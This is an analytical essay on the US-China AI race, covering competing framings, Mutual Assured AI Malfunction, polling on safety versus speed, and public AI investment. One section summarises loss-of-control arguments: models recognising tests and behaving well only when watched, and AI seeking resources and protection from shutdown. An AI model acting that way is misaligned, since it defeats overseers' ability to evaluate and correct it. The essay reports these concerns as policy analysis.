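No government in the table treats losing control of AI as its main worry. The 2021 commissioners considered foreign influence operations a serious threat, but the 2025 American texts give them much less attention. This is consistent with the closure of the agencies that used to track them.

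### A race for dominance

The case for racing depends on the same feedback loop as the American export packages. Revenue from wide use funds better AI, customers are slow to leave, and the leader's practices become the standards everyone else follows. If this is right, second place is worth far less than first, and a year's delay now may be impossible to make up later. People who make this case put economic uses first, expect military strength to follow, and say little about persuasion.

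Unlike a race, competition in AI has no finishing line, short of superintelligence. The country with the largest AI ecosystem this year may not have it next year, whereas nothing the Soviet Union did after the Moon landing in July 1969 could change the result of that race.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) proposes adding a marathon to the sprint. The winner would be the country with the largest net benefits, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 10 from AI and loses 4 to these harms, while a slower one gains 8 and loses 1, the slower country leads by 7 to 6. A safety rule that is a handicap in the sprint therefore helps in the marathon if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefits lost to delay.

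It is also doubtful that the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traced claims of such an effort almost entirely to people and companies linked to the United States. Many of the lobbyists who repeat these claims work for technology firms, which benefit if US policymakers believe regulation would help China.

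China's published strategies partly support Rendall and colleagues, but a secret programme would not appear in them, and some Chinese companies aim higher than their government's documents. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke publicly about a path to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start racing if it becomes convinced the United States already is.

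### A short window before a decisive lead

Some analysts think the AI race can be won, and soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that AI would take over AI research within a few years, so that a lead of months might grow into military superiority that no rival could resist. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has similarly written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

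AI could threaten nuclear submarines, which protect a country's nuclear deterrent because an enemy can't find them. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensors would have advanced as much as they otherwise would in a century, and the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

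Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a large lead leaves time for safety work. A country that is two years ahead can spend six months making its system safe and still be well in front, which a country with a two-month lead can't do. On this view, people who worry about dangerous AI should want the more careful side to be far ahead.

The argument works only if the leader spends the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would share human goals. They also object that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on China standing by while the United States builds the decisive weapon, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States as well as deter one abroad.

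A lead in AI may also be lost through espionage. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, despite its strict security. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader, so nobody should count on having time for safety work at the end.

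Even without leaks, an advantage in AI might not quickly become a military one. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven. A state might pull ahead in software while its biology research still had to wait for laboratory results.

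The short-window framing puts military uses first and largely leaves out the economy that has to manufacture whatever the AI designs. But its supporters need to show only a modest probability that it is right, because a permanent defeat would do so much harm.

### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it and adopting those products, and each stage has its own limits on speed. A model may learn to read X-rays in a month, but a hospital still has to test it, insure it and change how its doctors work. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, giving governments time to adapt.

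The security officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed often agreed about adoption. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. OpenAI has an interest in adoption because it sells AI, but Danzig's remark also implies that a better model wouldn't help such a force much.

This framing puts economic uses first and is the closest to China's AI+ policy. Its supporters want governments to train people and make institutions resilient, and they see little reason to hurry towards a particular model. Its main weakness is that attackers don't have to wait for a hospital's approval process. Hackers were exploiting the BeyondTrust flaw within four days. AI companies can also adopt their own tools much faster than a ministry can, so AI research may speed up while most of the economy changes slowly.

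### A danger that rivals share

Rendall and colleagues think a country in an AI race would risk losing the race, starting a war or losing control of the AI it built. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, and the third would threaten the winner too.

The argument that AI may be hard to control starts with training, in which developers reward a model for what it does without fully knowing why it does it. Frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how they will behave afterwards. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal, including a harmful one. Nobody has shown how to rule out the pursuit of harmful goals by systems far more capable than people, and a race to build such systems leaves less time to find a way.

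Careful countries can't solve the problem alone, because the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 percent.

Whether rivals could agree to hold back depends partly on what each expects to gain from winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contrasts two models from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Suppose each country scores 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a country that holds back alone scores 0. In one of the models, the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone scores highest, say 4, so each country races whatever it expects the other to do.

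In a trust dilemma, racing alone scores only 2, because even the winner risks war or loss of control. Each country now prefers restraint if its rival also holds back. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. The governments wouldn't need to trust each other completely, and inspections could provide much of the confidence they lack.

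American and Chinese leaders may not see the AI race as a trust dilemma. A leader who thinks winning is worth 4 will race even if the true figure is 2. A small chance of extinction is a strong reason for restraint, but someone who fears permanent rule by a rival can use the same reasoning to argue for racing, so the scale of the danger can't settle the matter.

This framing puts none of AI's three uses first, because the main danger it identifies comes from the AI system itself rather than from how anyone plans to use it. It therefore offers little to a defence minister who must deal with drones next month, but it does explain why a country might not be safe even if it beats its rivals.

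### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

Four years after his commission reported, Schmidt co-wrote the best-known proposal for managing the danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, staying competitive and deterring states from using superintelligence to dominate others. They call the deterrence part Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

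The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, the other states would be at the rival's mercy, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would start with spying, then move on to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

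Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the motive and the means, so MAIM would partly emerge without a treaty. They want governments to make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, allowing inspections and building data centres away from cities. One line that states could forbid each other to cross, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

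Critics of superintelligence deterrence doubt that governments could see a rival crossing a red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors.

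A government could also mistake harmless work for a rush to build superintelligence. If the American and Chinese governments each had a 1 percent chance of making this mistake in any month, the chance of at least one such mistake in five years would be about 70 percent. Officials might check before attacking, but they might also believe they had no time.

Analysts also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. In either case, the start of recursion may be hard to recognise, because researchers can hand over their work to AI gradually.

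It is also unclear whether the threat is credible. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide, that most AI companies have poor security, and that the chip supply chain is easy to disrupt. These are good reasons to think that sabotage could delay a project, but weaker reasons to think it could stop one for good, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes. If companies learned to resist hackers, the only remaining threat would be missile attacks, which would make the arrangement much more dangerous.

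Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a government from pursuing an AI project, because it would lose about as much by giving the project up as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that repeated sabotage would still slow the rival and force it to spend money on protection. That is a plausible defence of sabotage, but in making it they concede that deterrence may fail.

Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Cold War deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on striking before a rival finishes its AI project. Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison has become less reassuring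 since they made it in September 2025. Years of sabotage, starting with Stuxnet, did not prevent the war of 2026, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a fair reply to much of this criticism when they argue that the pressure to attack comes from the race, not from their proposal. Without it, states might still sabotage each other, with no agreed limits. In their critique *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any country could get far enough ahead to create that pressure, because the United States and China are only months apart. If they are right, the danger that MAIM addresses is smaller, and MAIM is less necessary.

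Mazarr would prefer that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, combined with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a large effort to make society resilient to attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States prepare for a wide range of outcomes instead of trying to win or slow the race. Resilience is useful whether AI develops quickly or slowly, so it is the safer place to start. But Mazarr's plan depends on gradual progress, and it keeps both countries investing heavily enough not to fall behind. If progress were sudden, they might break a promise not to attack.

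### Arms races, nuclear weapons and electricity

The phrase "arms race" fits the military part of the competition, and the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 describes military AI in those terms. When one side fields drones that can withstand jamming, the other has to counter them, and both may end up poorer without being any safer.

The term "arms race" fits AI as a whole badly. A Chinese hospital with better diagnostic software doesn't make any American less safe, and may produce research that American patients can use. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend to reject the term for this reason. Some prefer "technology race", which keeps the useful warning that closely matched rivals are tempted to take risks. In one model in the review, work on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems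 sooner.

AI is also harder to measure than missiles. In 1960, American politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, when the United States was in fact ahead. Governments comparing their AI with a rival's have no equivalent of satellite photographs of launch sites, so a similar mistake could last longer.

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI's potential for catastrophe and for its supply chain. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make, and a frontier model needs advanced chips, which come from even fewer factories. Both technologies have civilian uses and could do enormous harm. Nuclear history also suggests that fairness matters in international control. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American superiority.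 The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, once both superpowers were vulnerable and each had an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb.

Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI when it comes to control, because governments own the warheads while private companies build the leading AI models, which, unlike warheads, can be copied over the internet. Some nuclear comparisons are also little more than advertising. Zhu quotes the chief executive of Palantir, which sells advanced military software, as saying that using such software against an ordinary army is like using tactical nuclear weapons against conventional ones.

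Deterrence works differently too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*Prize needed = (cost of acting + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success*

If a strike has a 10 percent chance of success, and the attacker loses 1 unit of value by acting and another 100 from retaliation if the strike fails, the prize has to be worth at least 910 units to justify attacking. Doubling the damage from retaliation raises this to 1,810, so harsher retaliation makes an attack less attractive.

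In a race to superintelligence, failure means that the leader loses control, and the country that waited suffers as well. If a country is sure that its rival will go ahead with the same chance of success, waiting doesn't protect it. The expected damage is the same whether it races or waits, so racing is better if the prize exceeds the cost of acting divided by the chance of success, which is 10 here. With a prize of 20, the country expects to lose 89 by racing and 90 by waiting, so racing is slightly better, however large the shared damage. This holds only if the rival would go ahead, so each side's belief about the other matters a great deal.

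Electricity is the best of the three comparisons for AI's everyday economic use. Factory owners first used electric motors just to replace the central steam engine, as Pruet and colleagues note, and it took decades to redesign factories around them. Many offices are now similarly adding AI to old procedures. A government that compares AI to electricity will invest in training and worry less about who invented the latest model.

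The comparison between AI and electricity works well for an office chatbot but poorly for a system that does AI research. Such a system can help design its successor, whereas electricity never helped engineers design the next power station. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which was never a concern with generators. And a model can be copied across a border in minutes, while each new town that wanted electricity had to build a power plant or connect to one.

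## What evidence there is that these descriptions change policy

If a government compares AI to electricity and then spends more on training, the comparison may not have caused the spending, because a minister who already wanted to fund training would also find the comparison useful. Researchers have studied how often people describe AI as a race, whether this description catches legislators' attention and whether it changes voters' minds. They know much less about how it affects policy decisions, which are few and which nobody can assign at random.

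### How a description could shape a decision

Suppose a developer proposes a large data centre in a county that is already short of electricity. If officials treat it as a building project, the county and the electricity regulator decide on it as they would any other application, and a resident's complaint about higher bills is what a public hearing is for. If officials treat it as part of a contest with China, the proposal may reach the president. The defence department can then claim the lead, the resident's complaint sounds petty, and lawyers can look for emergency powers or defence money to speed up the work.

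A framing can therefore affect the agenda, the choice of ministry, the objections that sound legitimate, and the powers and money available. On the choice of ministry, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) notes that a framing can change who seems to have the expertise or authority to decide. When an issue is complex and few voters follow it, officials and companies tend to settle it among themselves. Describing AI as a question of who gains and who loses draws more people in, while describing it as a military contest can leave the decisions to officials and companies. Secrecy has a similar effect. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that security agencies can classify information and restrict who takes part in a programme, so critics may not know enough to object.

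*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies deliberately use talk of an arms race to make regulation look like a handicap.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order making developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. He did this under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The security argument gave him a power that an argument about consumer protection would not have.

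### Securitisation and its audience

In the most dramatic version of this process, which political scientists call securitisation, someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the theory during 1990s debates about what "security" means, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). In their account, an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully describes it as one, whether or not the danger is real.

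In securitization theory, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) describe it in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker claims that something valuable faces a threat to its existence and asks for measures that go beyond normal politics. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. For example, a president might tell Congress that Chinese AI threatens American security and ask it to waive environmental rules for data centres. If Congress refuses, the attempt has failed, however alarming the speech was.

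The audience is also the least developed part of the theory, as *The Audience in Securitization Theory* acknowledges. It could be the voters, the legislature or a few officials who control a budget. *High vs. Low AGI* treats American export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment and visa limits for Chinese researchers as successful securitisation, made easier by existing rivalry with China. But if the policy is the only evidence that an audience accepted the threat, that acceptance can't also explain the policy. A fair test would name the audience in advance and measure its opinion separately. Scholars have not agreed on a way to do this, and E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* argues that the theory makes a precise method hard to construct.

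Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. They distinguished the language of threat, which names an adversary and justifies secrecy or unusual powers, from the language of risk, which looks for the causes of possible harm and justifies precautions. Regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with an adversary once. Militarisation appeared with an adversary 18 times. Biden's order mainly used the language of risk even though it relied on a defence law, so a government can use exceptional powers without naming an enemy.

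They also found that a text's language depended on which part of the government produced it. That complicates the idea that a framing decides which ministry leads, since a ministry that already leads will choose a framing that suits its work. With 25 hand-picked texts, the study can show which words and proposals appear together, but not which came first.

### Who describes AI as a race

For *Mainframes*, the Georgetown University think tank CSET searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It counted any description of AI as a race between two or more parties, from an "arms race" to a "battle for talent", and recorded whether the writer or speaker was explaining the world, urging a change or criticising the description itself.

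The number of articles with this competition framing grew, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan and seven years before the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips. The share of press coverage is therefore a poor predictor of when governments act. Most uses of the framing were explanations rather than calls for action. The Americans who used it to urge action came mostly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense, while those from other countries came mostly from the French and Russian governments.

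*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 125,567 articles about AI from 2012 to 2020. Competition was more common than the other three framings (killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush), but it appeared in only 1.3 percent of the AI articles from 2020. More than 95 percent of all the articles used none of the four. The true share that used the competition framing is probably higher, because the software looked for words such as "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI and would have missed articles that made the same point at greater length.

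PR Newswire, a paid press-release service, was the largest single source of the competition framing, with 380 of the 1,702 uses. It and two similar services together accounted for about 30 percent. Much of the competition framing in this sample was therefore companies' own publicity, although some of it concerned business rivals rather than countries.

Schiff looked for the competition framing in tweets by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. The share of their AI tweets that used it rose from almost nothing to around 25 percent. To find out whether the public had prompted this rise, he compared the tweets with 4.9 million from ordinary users. When the public tweeted much more than usual about AI, members posted about 22 percent more on the subject that week, but he found no measurable link for the competition framing. Schiff suggests that members may have taken the framing from military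 and foreign policy specialists instead. However, only 187 of their tweets used it, too few to rule out a modest public influence, and he warns against treating any of the links as proof of cause.

The share of these tweets that discussed ethics grew even faster, from almost nothing to about half. Yet the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have made companies check their software for bias, died without a vote, while the US Innovation and Competition Act passed the Senate in 2021. This is only one pair of bills, but it suggests that legislators don't always pass bills on the topics they discuss most.

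### Experiments on legislators and voters

Randomised experiments, like those on chatbots, can distinguish cause from coincidence. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, by Schiff and Schiff (2024), reports one on lawmakers. In late 2021 the researchers and a think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some received a story, for example about competition between the US and China or about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information, and a control group received only basic facts about the think tank.

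Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely than the control group to click on a link or to sign up for or attend an online seminar. If 10 in 100 would have done so anyway, 13 would do so after receiving the story. Expert information worked equally well, and emails about economic and geopolitical competition did no better than emails about ethics.

This is the best evidence that a framing can help put AI on a legislator's agenda, though it does not show that framing AI as a race with China is especially effective. It is weak evidence about policy, because it measures clicks rather than votes and because state legislators don't control armies or exports. The journal version, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, describes the recipients as legislative offices, so some of the clicks may have come from assistants.

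Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arms race messages on the public in a 2018 survey, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. One group read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official. A second read that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages.

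Only the message quoting Musk had a clear effect, and it reduced support for racing, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The message quoting Hawking contained the same claim about war but changed little, so the result may depend on the speaker or the exact words, or it may be chance. Three messages and two questions gave six comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, at least one of six independent comparisons would show a false effect about a quarter of the time.

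The design also limits what the failure of the other messages can show. All participants, including the control group, had first read that "leading analysts" believed an AI arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of a further message on people who had just heard about the race, not the effect of hearing about it in the first place.

An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, comes closer to that. It asked voters about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits. The poll had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from people giving the answer they thought the pollster wanted.

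### Why Americans can want both a lead and safety rules

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans in the spring of that year. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 37 percent rated it 10. RAND took this as a sign that the public agrees with the White House about the AI race. But the question didn't ask people what they would give up for that leadership, and they could have rated any number of other goals just as highly.

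The race looks less urgent when surveys offer other answers or ask about other priorities. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June said it was extremely or very important for their country to lead, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too or not at all important. RAND's 72 percent probably includes many people who would have told Pew "somewhat". In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of 2,140 adults surveyed in September agreed with the title. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

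Other polls have asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found a small preference for staying ahead. Most later polls found a preference for safety, including a 2025 Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), a Fox News poll (reported by Balara, 2025, in *Voters say go slow on AI development*) and a survey of 2,702 registered voters (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

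| Poll | The choice | For speed or the lead | For safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | Stay at the frontier, or develop AI responsibly even if countries like China take the lead | 43% | 35% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Develop AI as fast as possible, or keep safety rules even if progress is slower | 9% | 80% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, or develop AI carefully | 2 in 10 | 8 in 10 |
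| Swartz, April 2026 | Protect the lead, or have stricter rules even if the lead may pass to China | Minority | Majority |

The RAND result and the later polls are compatible because people can value the lead highly and still value safety more. RAND asked whether people value the lead, while Swartz asked whether they value it more than safety.

In Gallup's sample, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted safety rules even if development slowed. At least 59 percent must therefore have held both views (79 + 80 − 100). The two views are compatible, since a country that starts ahead can slow down somewhat and still lead.

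Support for safety is weaker when it would mean losing the lead. The Gallup question mentioned only slower progress, whereas Dupont and colleagues mentioned China taking over. Opinion may also have changed between 2024 and 2026, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a similar result from a Politico poll in September 2026. In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind.

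Some of the groups that commission these polls also have a stake in the results. A coalition of artists whose work AI threatens commissioned the poll reported in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 78 percent of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards, while 8 percent preferred no regulation. Support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the question, so advocates can choose the figure that suits them. Still, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had little reason to exaggerate support for slowing down, because Eric Schmidt founded it to continue his commission's work on competing with China.

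If the public is the audience that securitisation theory requires, it has accepted only part of the claim. Most Americans agree that AI leadership matters, but not that it justifies dropping safety rules. Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage, and 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. Either his description only needs to persuade a narrower audience, such as officials and his party in Congress, or his policy doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

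### Cause or excuse

People can also adopt a description to support a decision they have already made. A company that wants lighter rules has a reason to call AI a race whether or not it believes there is one, and so does a ministry that wants a larger budget. The people CSET found urging action were often in the technology industry or the Pentagon, as one would expect whether the description came before the decision or after it.

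A speech is therefore poor evidence of a motive. Suppose an official who truly fears China would give a speech about the race 90 percent of the time, and one who wanted the policy anyway would do so 80 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, hearing the speech raises the chance that the fear is genuine only from 50 to 53 percent. Support for a measure that hurts the official's own department is stronger evidence. If the first official would support it 60 percent of the time and the second only 15 percent, seeing that support raises the chance from 50 to 80 percent. Similarly, a chip company that warns of a race with China is more believable if it also accepts limits on its sales there than if it asks for fewer limits.

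Dates can help too, because a company that asked for the same exemption before anyone was talking about China is probably using the race as an excuse. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examines the comments that companies and campaigners sent the White House in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan. Researchers could compare those comments with older lobbying records.

Comparing countries is another way to test how much a description of AI changes policy by itself. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps the words used around ideas such as safety in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure for the state to manage along with the rest of society. The study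 attributes these differences to how each government already works. If that is right, the same warning about AI would lead to different rules in Brussels and Washington, so the wording can explain only part of the resulting policy.

The clearest test of whether descriptions of AI change policy is a case where the policy changes but the description doesn't. In July 2026 Trump said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period", the South China Morning Post reported. He had said much the same a year earlier. In between, his administration both tightened and loosened the rules on selling chips to China. His description can't explain those changes because it stayed the same, so the cause must be something that did change, such as a trade negotiation, a lobbying campaign or new information about Chinese chips.

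The description of AI as a race could still have been necessary, because without widespread belief in the race there might have been no chip controls to loosen. A policy that stayed the same after the description changed would be evidence against even this weaker role. Both presidents required licences to sell the most advanced chips to China, although Biden's order focused mainly on risk and Trump's plan on dominance. But Biden also warned about adversaries using AI for cyberattacks and weapons, so the two descriptions had enough in common to support the same rule.

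The idea of a race with China can justify either withholding chips to slow China down or selling them to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. It doesn't determine which policy a president chooses, but it may help shift the decision from regulators to the president. Researchers could look for this shift in public records by checking which department signs a rule, which committees hold hearings on it, and whether the government skips the usual period for public comment.

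## Public investment justified by strategy

Companies already invest heavily in AI. In early 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more than $600 billion between them that year, much of it in data centres. A government that adds public money has to explain what these companies would leave undone, which is much easier if it calls AI strategic.

### The economic case, and how strategy widens it

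Economists usually start the case for public investment with benefits that firms can't capture. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would earn its owner $90 million, while other firms would gain $30 million by learning from it. The country would gain $20 million overall, but no company will build the project at a loss of $10 million, so a subsidy of slightly more than $10 million is worth paying. If the project would earn its owner $110 million, the company would build it anyway, and a subsidy would only add to its profit.

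Framing a project as strategic adds national security to its benefits. If officials value the security gain at $50 million, they can justify a project that earns its owner only $40 million, because the total benefit is still $120 million. Their estimate may be right, but nobody can observe the $50 million, and a high enough estimate would justify any project.

Paying for security of supply is like buying insurance. If making chips at home costs $1 billion a year more than importing them, and a cut-off would cost the country $50 billion, a domestic plant that prevents the whole loss is worth having once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2 percent a year. An official who expects a long contest with China will probably give higher estimates of both the damage and the likelihood of a cut-off.

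One argument for public investment is that some projects are too large, or pay off too slowly, for private investors. This argument is weak in the United States, where companies raise hundreds of billions of dollars themselves, and stronger in Europe, where AI companies are much smaller.

### Grants, shares, contracts, power and computers

Officials choose who receives a grant, but a tax credit goes to any company that meets the conditions, so its final cost depends on how many do. The US tax credit for chip factories covers 35 percent of the cost of qualifying buildings and equipment that enter service in 2026 or later, up from 25 percent.

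When a government takes equity in a company, taxpayers get a share of any profit. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, nearly all of which it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid. A defence contract buys a product and gives the supplier a dependable customer.

Faster permits and power connections cost governments little but can be worth more to a developer than cash. The wait to connect a data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Governments also pay for computers that researchers and small companies can use.

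| Instrument | United States | China | European Union | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and tax credits | $6.6 billion for TSMC's Arizona plants (2024) | 600 million yuan ($84 million) in Shanghai vouchers for renting compute (2025) | €5 billion from Germany for a TSMC-led plant in Dresden (2024) | $1 billion in Qatari incentives for investors in technology and other industries (2025) |
| State equity | $8.9 billion in Intel (2025) | 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in the third national chip fund (2024) | Up to €10 billion from France's public investment bank by 2029 | $3 billion in xAI from Saudi Arabia's Humain (2026) |
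| Defence contracts | Up to $200 million each for four AI companies (2025) | At least $1.6 billion a year on military AI, by a 2021 CSET estimate | About €1.1 billion from the European Defence Fund for all kinds of research (2025) | 50 autonomous drones for the United Arab Emirates, price unpublished (2025) |
| Permits and power | 16 federal sites offered for data centres (2025) | Local subsidies that halve some data centres' power bills (2025) | Four French sites with 2 gigawatts of power (2025) | $6 billion solar and battery plant in Abu Dhabi (2025) |
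| Public computing | $1 billion partnership with AMD for two supercomputers, partly private money (2025) | 43.5 billion yuan ($6 billion) in regional computing hubs by mid-2024 | €500 million for the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany (2025) | 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for Abu Dhabi's government cloud and AI services (2025–27) |

These amounts can't be ranked against each other, because some are ceilings, some cover many years, and the French and Chinese funds expect to get money back. In the Gulf, it is hard to separate public investment from private, because the state owns many of the investors. Humain, for example, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

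### Stargate's 500 billion dollars

The Stargate project is a new company, though President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, which made it look like a federal programme. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* says the company "intends to invest" $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. It says the project will secure American leadership in AI and provide a "strategic capability" for national security.

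None of the investment announced for Stargate came from the federal budget. The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investment company SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, so the only state with a direct stake was a foreign one. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank would borrow part of the first $100 billion and that the other $400 billion would come from existing and new investors. Much of the $500 billion therefore still depended on lenders and investors agreeing to provide it.

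Fifteen months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at all seven American sites, but only 0.6 of the more than 9 planned gigawatts in operation. If the whole project costs $500 billion, a gigawatt costs about $55 billion, and the capacity in operation represents about $33 billion. That figure excludes money already spent on unfinished buildings. Epoch AI thought the project could still be finished by 2029, but OpenAI had already dropped an expansion in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft had taken over the neighbouring site.

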